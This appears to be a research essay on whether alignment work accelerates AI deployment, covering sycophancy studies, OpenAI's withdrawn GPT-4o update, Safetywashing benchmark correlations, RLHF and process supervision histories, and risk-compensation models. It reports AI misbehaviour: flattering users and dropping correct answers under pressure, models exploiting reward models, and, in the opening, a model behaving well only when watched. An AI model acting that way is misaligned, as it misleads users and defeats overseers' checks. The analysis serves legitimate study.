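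A model that misbehaves only when unobserved will pass any check in which it can tell it is being watched. Such a model could be an excellent product for years. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that, in AISI's testing, many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model are weakening, a sign that a model's reliability as a product and its deeper trustworthiness can diverge.

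### OpenAI's withdrawn update

Sycophancy is the hard case because the users best placed to complain about it often enjoy it. OpenAI learned this in April 2025 from an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

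OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of the causes. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, the company scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

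OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem. The model did well on its standard tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, while some of OpenAI's expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and launched it. It later called this the wrong decision, promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, and started adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process.

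This episode supports both sides of the argument about whether firms would fix such failures anyway. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, without waiting for a research breakthrough, so a company can act fast when a fault embarrasses it. But the sycophantic version had scored better on OpenAI's measures of customer satisfaction, and the flattery had to become blatant before anyone stopped it. Milder sycophancy existed before the update and has continued since.

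### Do people prefer models that flatter them?

The best-known experiments are in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (Science, 2026). The researchers first gave 11 models a large number of personal questions and statements and counted how often each model endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. The prompts included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

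The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. Half talked to a version of GPT-4o instructed to endorse their behaviour, and half to a version instructed to disapprove. Those who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 25% more "in the right" afterwards and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

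Across the experiments, people also rated the sycophantic responses 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the live chats, they said they were 13% more likely to come back with similar questions, and they had more trust in the model's competence and integrity. Many described the sycophantic model as "objective" or "fair". This study suggests that private customers often don't notice sycophancy, and that they reward it when they can compare.

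The comparison has a serious weakness, however. According to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same study, the other chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Few people would enjoy eight rounds of that, even if the chatbot were right, so the experiment may have measured a dislike of being condemned as much as a taste for flattery. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and say that people often took neutral responses as approval.

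Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a sycophantic version of an AI with a neutral one, which set out several points of view without taking sides, and a challenging one, which raised counterarguments. All three had the same instructions about tone. In one of the paper's five studies, 500 people had a short conversation with each version, unlabelled and in random order, and picked the one they most wanted to continue with. They chose the sycophantic version 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who preferred the challenging version tended to say its advice was the most objective.

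That is a clear preference, but 45% wanted something else, and a company could sell to them. The longer study by the same team gives less reason to expect that other customers would learn to want something else. For three weeks, people in the AI groups discussed personal matters with their assigned version every other day. Those with the sycophantic version felt more understood than those with the neutral one, and the gap grew. They also ended up slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. A difference that small matters if it affects millions of people, but hardly anyone would notice it in their own life or attribute it to a chatbot.

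The newest measurements come from *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), which compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their standing instructions. The objective version was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful. Two versions were told to be sycophantic, one gently and one strongly, and the baseline had no added instructions about personality. To measure how well each version resisted pressure, the researchers asked it factual questions and then had a simulated user argue repeatedly for a different or wrong answer. They also had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions.

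| Version | Correct answers after pressure | Correct answers on a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 53.0% |
| Baseline | 59.6% | 54.3% |
| Gently sycophantic | 44.7% | 53.6% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 53.6% |

People rated the objective version lowest on respect and satisfaction. On a five-point scale, it averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, while the baseline averaged 4.41 and 4.26. Neither sycophantic version did significantly better than the baseline. If these results hold for other models, companies would not get better ratings by making an ordinary chatbot more flattering, but they would get worse ones by making it much less flattering. Competition would therefore keep sycophancy roughly where it is.

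Naveed and Fain note that nobody in their study knowingly chose wrong answers over right ones. They measured accuracy on factual questions but approval in policy discussions, where there was often no right answer. Their instructions changed the model's warmth as well as its willingness to disagree, so the low ratings might be a reaction to its manner. Ibrahim and colleagues kept the tone instructions constant and still found a preference for agreement, so manner is probably not the whole explanation. If it were, a company could easily solve the problem by teaching its chatbot to disagree more kindly.

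The size of the effect also shows that companies already know how to reduce sycophancy. A few paragraphs of instructions raised accuracy under pressure by 22 percentage points and barely changed the score on general knowledge. The objective version still gave in to pressure too often, and instructions may work less well in long conversations, so more research is needed. But for everyday advice, the main obstacle seems to be that customers don't ask for less sycophancy.

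### Flattery at work

An agent that processes invoices may flatter an employee, but its buyer is the company, which wants the right invoices paid. If the agent accepts a manager's mistaken claim that a supplier has raised its price, the manager may be pleased, but the company loses money and an auditor may find the mistake. The buyer of a companion chatbot or a personal adviser is also the person it flatters, and nobody audits their conversations.

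Suppose, for illustration, that flattery leads to a bad decision in 2% of conversations and each bad decision costs $500, an average loss of $10 a conversation. A company whose accounts department traces 80% of these losses to the agent would see a loss of $8 a conversation and pay up to that much for an agent that speaks up. Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with a sister might trace only 2% of the losses to its advice, and so see a loss of 20 cents. If that person values the flattery at $1, a seller who removes it makes the chatbot seem worth 80 cents less to them, even though the change spares them an average of $10 in harm.

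Market pressure to reduce sycophancy at work depends on the task. In a second study, Naveed and Fain had 198 people write two emails, one about a wrong delivery and one about noisy neighbours, and revise them with feedback from one of the four versions. Users of the objective version added the most text, but the quality of the final emails did not differ detectably between versions. An employer comparing those emails would have no reason to pay for a more honest assistant. The tasks were easy, though, so the writers may have needed little help.

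A sycophantic model has more opportunity to do damage when the work is harder. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites tests on medical and mathematical questions in which models behaved sycophantically in 58.2% of cases. In 14.7% of cases, they abandoned a correct answer for an incorrect one after the user disagreed. When people review a model's work, a mistaken reviewer can therefore lead the model to replace correct work with incorrect work. Review then adds errors as well as catching them, which makes it less valuable than assumed in the first section's calculation.

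Companies that sell agents for such work therefore have a commercial reason to reduce sycophancy. They can do so without changing their consumer chatbots, since different instructions can make the same model more or less agreeable. An employee in the accounts department is likely to work with a blunt agent but have a flattering adviser on their phone. Some office software will be somewhere in between, because employers often listen to their staff when choosing tools, and staff may prefer an assistant that praises their drafts.

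The experiments on trust also suggest that removing faults may not always speed up deployment. People trusted the flattering versions more, so if a company made its adviser more honest, users might rely on it less. Research that reduced sycophancy could therefore slow adoption for personal advice. Where a business measures results, the same research would help the agent pass its deployment threshold sooner.

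### Faults that shrink as models improve

A firm can also remove a fault without trying to, if the fault fades as its models become more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how many supposed safety properties improve in this way. The team, led from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, wanted to know whether tests of AI safety measured safety at all or merely general ability. The title refers to presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

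The researchers first collected the results of many models on a dozen benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics in a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. They then rescaled each column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counted for more just because its scores were more spread out.

They then reduced each row to a single number using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of columns that varies most across the models. If B is the table and w is the list of weights, model i's capability score is (Bw)ᵢ. For 26 chat models, this score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the table. A model that was good at mathematics was usually good at most other things.

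Finally, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. This rank correlation is 100% if the rankings are identical, 0% if they are unrelated, and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety benchmark whose correlation with capability is near that level is hard to distinguish from another capability benchmark. They treated anything below 40% as low.

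| What the safety benchmark rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral norms | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Responses that people prefer, on two benchmarks | 62% and 79% |
| Stated confidence that matches accuracy | 20% |
| Avoiding bias, on three benchmarks | −37% to 33% |
| Refusing harmful requests despite tricks, on three benchmarks | −43% to −28% |
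| Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −50% |
| Avoiding sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −88% to −81% |

About half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capability, especially those for knowing facts, knowing moral norms and giving answers people like. A company that trains a larger model to win customers will improve on all of those, so an alignment researcher who works on them is competing with the company's main business. The link disappeared or reversed for several kinds of behaviour. More capable models were more sycophantic, for example. This was also true of base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into chatbots (the correlation between capability and the safety score was −66%), so users' ratings can't be the only cause.

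The choice of measure can decide the result. A common measure of calibration is the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where lower is better. Rabanser and colleagues subtract it from 1 to score the predictability of agents. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always says 60%, while another is right 95% of the time and always says 95%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.0475, so the second looks far better calibrated when it is only more accurate. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 95.5% between accuracy and the Brier score, but only 20.1% between accuracy and a separate measure of calibration. The predictability score for agents will therefore also rise with accuracy, even if calibration stays the same.

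These results are dated, since they cover models such as Llama-3 70B that current systems have long overtaken. The sample is also small, at 26 models. For the sycophancy correlation of −67%, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval from about −84% to −37%, and the true uncertainty is larger because several models came from the same families. Nor do the correlations establish causes. A company with the money to train a large model may also do more safety training, which would make safety seem to result from size.

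Later evidence from other methods supports the same conclusion. Vladimir Gubailovsky's *AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more*, an article in the Russian magazine TechInsider, describes a Stanford study of how known weaknesses of language models have changed over the years. Nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them, and the newest models hardly ever invented references. Three weaknesses had grown worse, including sycophancy. Naveed and Fain's experiment showed directly, as correlations can't, that sycophancy can change within a single model while its general knowledge stays the same.

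The figure of 16 months gives a rough idea of how much difference outside researchers could make. If a fault would have disappeared after 16 months anyway, outside researchers could bring the fix forward by at most 16 months, even if they fixed the fault on the day it was discovered. But this assumes that firms fixed the faults alone. The difference would be larger if some faults disappeared because outside researchers described them, built tests for them and published remedies, which may have happened.

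### What firms will pay for

Firms have strong reasons to fund work on reducing factual errors, overstated results that customers can check, and expensive actions that agents take without asking. They also have good reasons to reduce sycophancy in agents whose results a business measures. They have much weaker reasons to reduce it in companions and personal advisers, to stop models from gaming public benchmarks, to prevent very rare disasters that would mostly harm others, or to find out how a model behaves when nothing suggests it is being watched.

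This division weakens the argument about alignment research. Customers don't hire people to check for faults they never notice. Most of the neglected faults therefore don't delay deployment, and fixing them would displace few workers. Firms are already spending heavily to remove most of the faults that keep reviewers employed, so outside research on those faults has less effect on when jobs are automated.

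The argument is strongest for faults that customers fear but cannot measure. A bank might keep people checking an agent's payments because it can't rule out that the agent would behave differently if nobody checked. A seller can't charge much for removing a fault if it can't prove the fault is gone, so firms may underinvest in the problem for years. A published method that reliably detected hidden misbehaviour would give the bank that proof, and the bank might then lay off the reviewers.

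## Have alignment methods sped up deployment before?

Alignment researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method behind ChatGPT. OpenAI also promoted process supervision, which rewards a model for each correct step of its reasoning, partly as a safety method, and it turned out to improve results. If alignment research brings deployment forward, the effect should be easiest to see in cases like these. To estimate that effect, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened without the research. We can't infer from a product's use of a method how long the product would have taken to arrive without it.

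### How RLHF works

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Paul Christiano (2023) explains why he worked on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people judge its actions and train it to take the ones they rated highly. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought human judgments were too expensive for this. He wanted to get the basic version working so that researchers could move on to the harder problem of supervising AI whose work people can't easily judge.

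OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of text from the internet, so it might respond to a question with more questions. OpenAI called the retrained version InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three steps of the retraining, for which OpenAI hired 40 contractors.

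1. The contractors write good responses to a sample of prompts, and GPT-3 learns to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors rank several of the model's responses to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the responses they prefer. This step used about 33,000 prompts.
3. The first model goes through reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts, with the reward model supplying the scores.

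The scores in the second step have a precise meaning. If the reward model gives two responses the scores a and b, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

1/(1 + e^(b − a)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the contractors' actual choices as likely as possible.

The reward model only approximates what people want, so a model trained hard against it can drift towards odd responses that score well but that nobody would choose. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting. Let p be the probability that the model in training gives a certain response, and p₀ the probability that the imitating model from the first step would give it. Training then maximises the average of

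score − β log(p/p₀),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The target is noisy even so, because the contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

### What InstructGPT gained

The contractors preferred InstructGPT's responses to GPT-3's even when InstructGPT had only 1.3 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as GPT-3. When the models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. On tasks such as summarising, where the model should use only the text it is given, 21% of InstructGPT's responses contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's.

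Training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that spending more on aligning existing models was, at that time, more cost-effective than training larger ones, at least for the tasks OpenAI's customers brought. OpenAI's alignment team was therefore pointing out that its work had commercial value.

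The method also lowered scores on some tests of reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues called such a loss an alignment tax and worried that a high tax would tempt companies to use unaligned models. They recovered most of the lost performance by mixing in some of GPT-3's original kind of training.

These results are better evidence that RLHF sped up adoption than that it removed the need for people to check the output. A model that makes things up in 21% of its summaries does so far too often for a careful organisation to stop checking them. Customers who had to read GPT-3's output would have had to read InstructGPT's too, but they would have found it more useful.

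The comparison with GPT-3 is also little help in working out what would have happened without reinforcement learning, because OpenAI would not have left GPT-3 unchanged. A more relevant comparison is with the model from the first step, which was trained only to imitate the contractors. InstructGPT beat that model 73% of the time, so reinforcement learning added something that one round of imitation had not. But imitation took only 4.9 petaflop/s-days, and OpenAI could have run more rounds of it.

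### ChatGPT and the $10 billion

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and did not expect it to be a hit. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman recalls that the company had to pay about 200 people to test it. GPT-4, a much stronger model, had finished training in August, and he saw ChatGPT mainly as a way to get the infrastructure ready for GPT-4.

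Christiano published his defence of RLHF research less than two months after the launch. He argued that RLHF had mattered little to revenue so far, because imitation worked nearly as well and cruder tricks could fix the obvious problems. He expected it to matter more as models improved, but thought other people would have developed it by then anyway. He also argued that safety researchers were a small share of the field and weren't trying to speed it up, so they accounted for little of its overall progress. Finally, he thought that holding RLHF back would leave people underestimating AI for longer and make the change more abrupt once they found out.

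In a footnote added later, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years, and had perhaps made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He estimated that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He credited most of its success to RLHF, which he considered nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He added that colleagues who worked on RLHF had told him for years that nobody else was likely to do it.

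That last point makes such research harder to defend, because a researcher can't easily argue both that the work matters because nobody else would do it and that it is harmless because somebody else would. Christiano answered that OpenAI's safety researchers did the work before it was worth much money, which gave them an early start on the next problem, and that companies would have done it once it became profitable. On this view, safety research gets a head start of several years, while products arrive at about the same time as they would have anyway. This is true only if companies catch up quickly once the work is profitable.

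Christiano also replied that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. He thought ChatGPT took off because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could use, whereas earlier models were aimed at developers, and because the public hadn't noticed how far models had come since 2020. People would have found out by the time GPT-4 appeared, if not before. ChatGPT was also built on GPT-3.5, a more capable model than GPT-3, so RLHF was not the only difference between them.

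Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the money than it first seemed. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, including spending inside companies such as Google. He guessed that about half of it could vary from year to year, and that half of this variation depended on how products did. The part that depended on products was therefore $50 billion to $125 billion, and $10 billion is 8 to 20% of that. Christiano had objected that if every important product and decision got credit on this scale, the credits would add up to far more than the actual variation. He withdrew part of this objection because the total variation comes from adding the variances of independent influences, not their sizes. A hundred independent influences of $10 billion each produce a standard deviation of only √(100 × 10²), or $100 billion.

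After seeing how broadly Habryka defined investment, Christiano said he could probably accept that ChatGPT had raised it by 2 to 5%. He guessed that the release had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the added investment went more directly into building advanced AI than most AI spending did. For comparison, if investment is growing by 50% a year, a lasting increase of 2 to 5% puts it about two and a half to six weeks ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

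### What OpenAI could have built without RLHF

These estimates concern the arrival of far more advanced AI. The effect on deployment depends on how long people would otherwise have waited for a useful chatbot. In 2024 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked OpenAI's John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, whether anybody could have made it with the company's public tools for retraining models. Schulman thought that someone with access to GPT-3.5 could have got "pretty close" without reinforcement learning, but that it would have been "non-trivial". In his view, one round of training on human-written answers would not have been enough. People would have had to edit the model's own answers and retrain it on them several times, which he said looks a bit more like reinforcement learning.

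This mostly supports Christiano, although the substitute was harder to build than "supervised training on good dialogues" suggests. Schulman knew the project better than either of the others, but he was describing an experiment nobody had run.

He also said that putting a chat interface on an earlier OpenAI model would have come "decently close". This is evidence that the interface mattered, but it doesn't show how a model would have done without RLHF, because OpenAI had trained the earlier model with reinforcement learning too. The effects of the interface and the training are also hard to separate, because the chat format improved the training data as well as the product. Contractors had found it confusing to judge whether a model had completed a text "in a helpful way", but they had an intuitive idea of how a helpful robot should talk.

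Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, may be the closest thing to a test. It was released in February 2023 and became notorious for its hostile replies. Habryka relied on outside speculation that Microsoft had used supervised training instead of RLHF, and concluded that the product wasn't commercially viable without RLHF. If the speculation was right, this is evidence against Christiano, because a model can score well on average on ordinary tasks and still behave badly when people provoke it. But Microsoft had also rushed the release and let the chatbot search the web, where users planted text to steer it, so its behaviour could have had several causes.

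It is also unclear how soon another company would have developed RLHF. In early 2023 its only major users were OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and people from OpenAI's early safety work had moved to both DeepMind and Anthropic. GPT-3 had been out for nearly two and a half years by then, a long time for other companies to overlook a cheap method that customers liked so much. This counts against the idea that they would have adopted RLHF as soon as it was profitable.

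People who argue about RLHF's impact often have different counterfactuals in mind, and the likely delay depends heavily on which one they choose.

| What is taken away | Nearest substitute | Likely delay to a popular chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Only the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 | The release of GPT-4 in March 2023 | About 15 weeks |
| Reinforcement learning, with OpenAI otherwise unchanged | Several rounds of supervised training | Perhaps some months, for a somewhat worse product |
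| All the early safety-motivated work on human feedback | Another group's version, once it was worth money | Unknown |

The 15-week estimate is the firmest, but it concerns a product launch rather than an alignment method. GPT-4 can't be used to show what would have happened without RLHF, because OpenAI used RLHF on it too. Nobody can estimate well how much later deployment would have come without RLHF, which is the delay that matters most for the argument about alignment research.

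GPT-4's history gives some support to the idea that unreliability delays deployment. According to Schulman, the first retrained versions, in 2022, were sometimes amazing, but they made a lot up and occasionally gave "unhinged" answers, so the model clearly wasn't ready for release. OpenAI launched it about six months after training ended. By May 2024, GPT-4 had gained about 100 points over its original version on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess, which means it would win about 64% of comparisons with the original. Schulman attributed most of this gain to post-training, which covers everything done to a model after it has learned to predict text. RLHF is only one part of post-training, though, and better data and repeated rounds of feedback also contributed.

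Safety researchers may have sped up AI more by building large models than by inventing RLHF. Christiano considered this the stronger argument that they had done harm. Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, has said that language models were scaled up because the existing ones weren't smart enough for RLHF. If so, GPT-3 was built partly to test an alignment method. But other leaders at OpenAI wanted larger models for other reasons, so GPT-3 might have been built at about the same time without him.

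### Process supervision and the negative alignment tax

Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes. The answer is right, but the method is invalid. Outcome supervision would reward this solution because it grades only the final answer. Process supervision grades each step, so it would mark the crossing-out as wrong.

OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) compared process-supervised and outcome-supervised reward models on MATH, a set of competition problems. OpenAI trained the process-supervised model on human labels for individual steps in a large number of solutions. A language model then wrote many solutions to each test problem, each reward model chose the one it ranked highest, and the researchers checked whether the final answer was correct. The process-supervised model chose better, and its advantage grew with the number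 of solutions to choose from. This is probably because a larger set is more likely to include a wrong solution that looks convincing, and a weaker reward model is more likely to choose it. *TextualVerifier* (2025) gives the process-supervised model's score as 78.2%.

The full paper, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), adds a more controlled comparison. The researchers used a large reward model in place of human annotators to train other reward models. These were trained on the same solutions, between 1 and 200 per problem, and differed only in the feedback they received: a label for every step, the large model's verdict on the whole solution, or only whether the final answer was correct. Feedback on every step worked best at every quantity of data. The large model's verdict on the whole solution was clearly better than a check of the final answer, which accepts correct answers reached by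 faulty reasoning, as in the simplification of 16/64.

This is much stronger causal evidence than anything available about ChatGPT, because only one thing varied. It shows that the method made reward models better at mathematics, but it would take several more steps to show that any product reached customers sooner.

OpenAI described the result as a "negative alignment tax". An alignment tax is the performance lost by choosing a safer method, so a negative one means that the safer method also performs better. OpenAI considered process supervision safer because it trains the model to reason in ways that people have approved. The company limited its claim to mathematics and said it was unknown how far the result would generalise. A reader of the LessWrong version of *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* objected that the experiments had only measured capability, and that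 the safety benefit rested on an analogy. The objection seems right, because the experiments showed that the method improved performance but did not measure how much safer it was.

A negative tax is a clear case of entanglement, the tendency of the same work to improve both safety and capability. OpenAI welcomed it because companies would adopt the method willingly. But companies also have reason to develop such a method themselves, so the alignment researchers' contribution is smaller. DeepMind researchers had already published a comparison of process and outcome feedback in late 2022, about six months before OpenAI's announcement. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, had earlier worked on safety at OpenAI, so the two efforts weren't fully independent.

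### What became of process supervision

Most published work on reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, has not relied on process supervision, though it could have become the main method for training them. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) write in *Save the Good Prefix* that most reinforcement learning for reasoning still relies on rewards for outcomes, and that step-by-step scores are often noisy.

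One reason is that a reward model that scores individual steps is itself learned, and a model in training can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that checking final answers with a program had removed this problem, and that learned judges of steps bring it back. Such judges also did worse on unfamiliar kinds of problems. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that existing ones typically fail on mathematics harder than the standard benchmarks. When an agent books travel or edits a database, it may not be clear whether a step was right until the task is over.

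Later researchers kept the idea but replaced human labels, which are expensive, with automatic ones, as *LeanPRM* (2026) recounts. One method, Math-Shepherd, has a model continue a solution many times from a given step and scores the step by how often the continuations reach the correct answer. If 6 of 8 succeed, the step might get a score of 0.75. *LeanPRM* takes its labels from Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and uses them to train a model that checks proofs written in ordinary language.

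These substitutes keep much of the practical benefit but lose part of the original safety case. A step that scores 0.75 in Math-Shepherd tends to lead to the right answer, but no person has approved the reasoning. Crossing out the sixes in 16/64 would score well because it gives the correct answer, 1/4, even though the method is invalid. Lean's labels are stricter because an invalid step fails the check, but they work only for problems that someone can state formally.

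Process supervision therefore probably did little to speed up deployment. It gave researchers a public dataset and better tools for checking mathematics, and it may have helped OpenAI's later models in ways the company hasn't described. But reasoning improved mainly through a cheaper kind of feedback that had less to do with alignment. In 2023 process supervision looked like a better example than RLHF of safety research speeding up capability, and its effect would have been easy to overestimate.

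### Recent products

Some recent products replace human oversight more directly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated safety check that the company now offers in place of many human approvals in its coding agent.

OpenAI's Brockman likewise told Stratechery in 2026 that safety, security and alignment were becoming "almost the bottleneck to development". If he is right, progress on alignment would now speed up AI development directly. But he was promoting a new model, Astra, which he called the company's most aligned yet. He also grouped alignment with security, so his remark doesn't show how much either one matters by itself.

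Another of his observations suggests that some reliability fixes are useful only briefly. OpenAI staff had spent much of the year writing detailed instructions telling its models how to do things at the company. With Astra, several of these instructions made performance worse, because the model could find better approaches on its own. Like fixes for faults that fade as models improve, such fixes can bring deployment forward by no more than the time until the next model arrives.

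A company could measure part of the effect by randomly assigning teams the same agent with or without a particular safety feature, then counting how much work each team released unreviewed and how many errors got through. This would show the feature's effect within that company, but the full effect also depends on when the company or its rivals would otherwise have built something equivalent, which the experiment cannot measure. The best available clue is how long competitors take to match a feature when its developer keeps the method secret.

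The choice of cases also exaggerates the effect. People argue about RLHF because ChatGPT became one of the fastest-growing products in history, while alignment methods that never reached a product don't get the same attention. Even if Habryka's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks is right for ChatGPT, the typical alignment project has presumably had a much smaller effect.

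## Does a more reliable system get used more safely, or only sooner?

Alignment research may be worth doing even if it brings deployment forward, as long as the systems are safer when they arrive. Whether they are safer depends on what companies do with the extra reliability. Companies could use a system as before and have fewer accidents, or they could release it earlier, check it less and give it riskier work until accidents are as common as they were.

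### A fixed threshold or several qualities

Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, discussed research on how well AI systems cope with situations unlike their training data. He expected progress there mostly to help companies release products sooner. In the comments, Paul Christiano asked whether this assumed that a company releases a product once its reliability reaches a set level, X. If so, research can't make the product more reliable at release, because companies always release at X. Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities together. If they release once reliability and speed add up to some total, a gain in reliability lets them release a slower but more reliable product.

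Critch replied that a fixed level was more or less what he meant. He called reliability "a strongly dominant factor" in real deployment decisions and thought treating it as the only factor was roughly correct. He thought this research did little directly for humanity's long-term fate, and he recommended it mainly for what researchers learn from doing it. He wasn't telling people to fear it for shortening timelines.

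A numerical example shows how much depends on this. Suppose a product gains 4 points of reliability and 12 points of speed a year, and a research result adds 8 points of reliability at once. With a fixed threshold for reliability, release comes 8/4, or two years, sooner, and the product is exactly as reliable as it would have been. With a threshold for the sum, which grows by 16 points a year, release comes only 8/16, or half a year, sooner. The product misses half a year of ordinary progress, so it arrives 6 points more reliable and 6 points slower. If r and v are the yearly gains in reliability and speed, users keep this share of the research gain:

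v/(r + v).

Critch's rule is the case in which v is zero, because other qualities either don't improve or don't count. If reliability improves slowly while other qualities improve fast, as Rabanser and colleagues found for agents, users keep most of a gain in reliability under Christiano's rule. Under Critch's rule, the same gain makes the release date much earlier, since ordinary progress would have taken years to match it.

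Both kinds of rule exist. Utah's agreement with Legion sets a fixed threshold of 98% agreement with doctors, however fast or cheap the system is. A firm choosing a coding assistant can accept a few more mistakes for a quicker answer. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes developers who care about safety but can't risk falling behind a rival. They give up a limited amount of usefulness for safety, so techniques that sacrifice less usefulness let them achieve more safety, which supports Christiano's view. But Redwood Research also warns that the model doesn't apply when a company is trying to satisfy regulators, outside assessors or its own uneasy staff, since it then does whatever satisfies them. If they demand a pass mark, the company has little reason to exceed it, as under Critch's rule.

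Critch and Christiano were both discussing the day of release, but products usually improve afterwards. In the example with a fixed threshold, users get the product two years early at level X, and by the original release date it is 8 points better than it would have been. That may be a good trade when the mistakes are ordinary, but for a failure that nobody can undo, which is what Critch worries about, two more years of exposure could matter more than any later improvement.

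### A better system that lets more errors through

A company can also make its results less safe by adopting a more reliable system. This happens in the opening section's example, where the reviewer catches 80% of errors and the company drops review once the error rate falls below 1%. The table shows how many errors go uncaught at several error rates.

| System's error rate | Does a person review the work? | Uncaught errors per million tasks |
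|---|---|---|
| 3% | Yes | 6,000 |
| 1.1% | Yes | 2,200 |
| 0.9% | No | 9,000 |
| 0.8% | No | 8,000 |
| 0.6% | No | 6,000 |
| 0.2% | No | 2,000 |

Uncaught errors fall steadily until the firm drops review, then jump to five times their previous level, because the reviewer had been catching four errors in five. The system must become five times more reliable to undo the jump, which takes about 2.3 years if its error rate halves every year.

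Critch's fixed threshold would keep safety constant on the day of release if the system worked alone both before and after. Here the reviewer helped make the results safe, so the same kind of threshold makes them worse. The firm isn't necessarily making a mistake, because it can save more on review than the extra errors cost.

### Trammell's model of risk compensation

Risk compensation means using a system more dangerously because it has become safer. The economist Philip Trammell built a simple model of it, with one developer who decides how far to push a dangerous technology. S is the amount of safety work that people have done. C combines how capable the system is with how widely the developer deploys it. The probability of survival, meaning that no catastrophe happens, is

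exp(−C/S).

The developer's payoff is 0 after a catastrophe and C + k otherwise. The constant k is how much better the developer considers life without AI than a catastrophe. The developer therefore chooses C to maximise

exp(−C/S) × (C + k).

The derivative with respect to C is

exp(−C/S) × [1 − (C + k)/S],

which is positive while C + k is below S and negative above it. The best choice is therefore

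C = S − k,

or C = 0 if S is no larger than k. Putting this choice into the first formula gives a survival probability of

exp(−(1 − k/S)).

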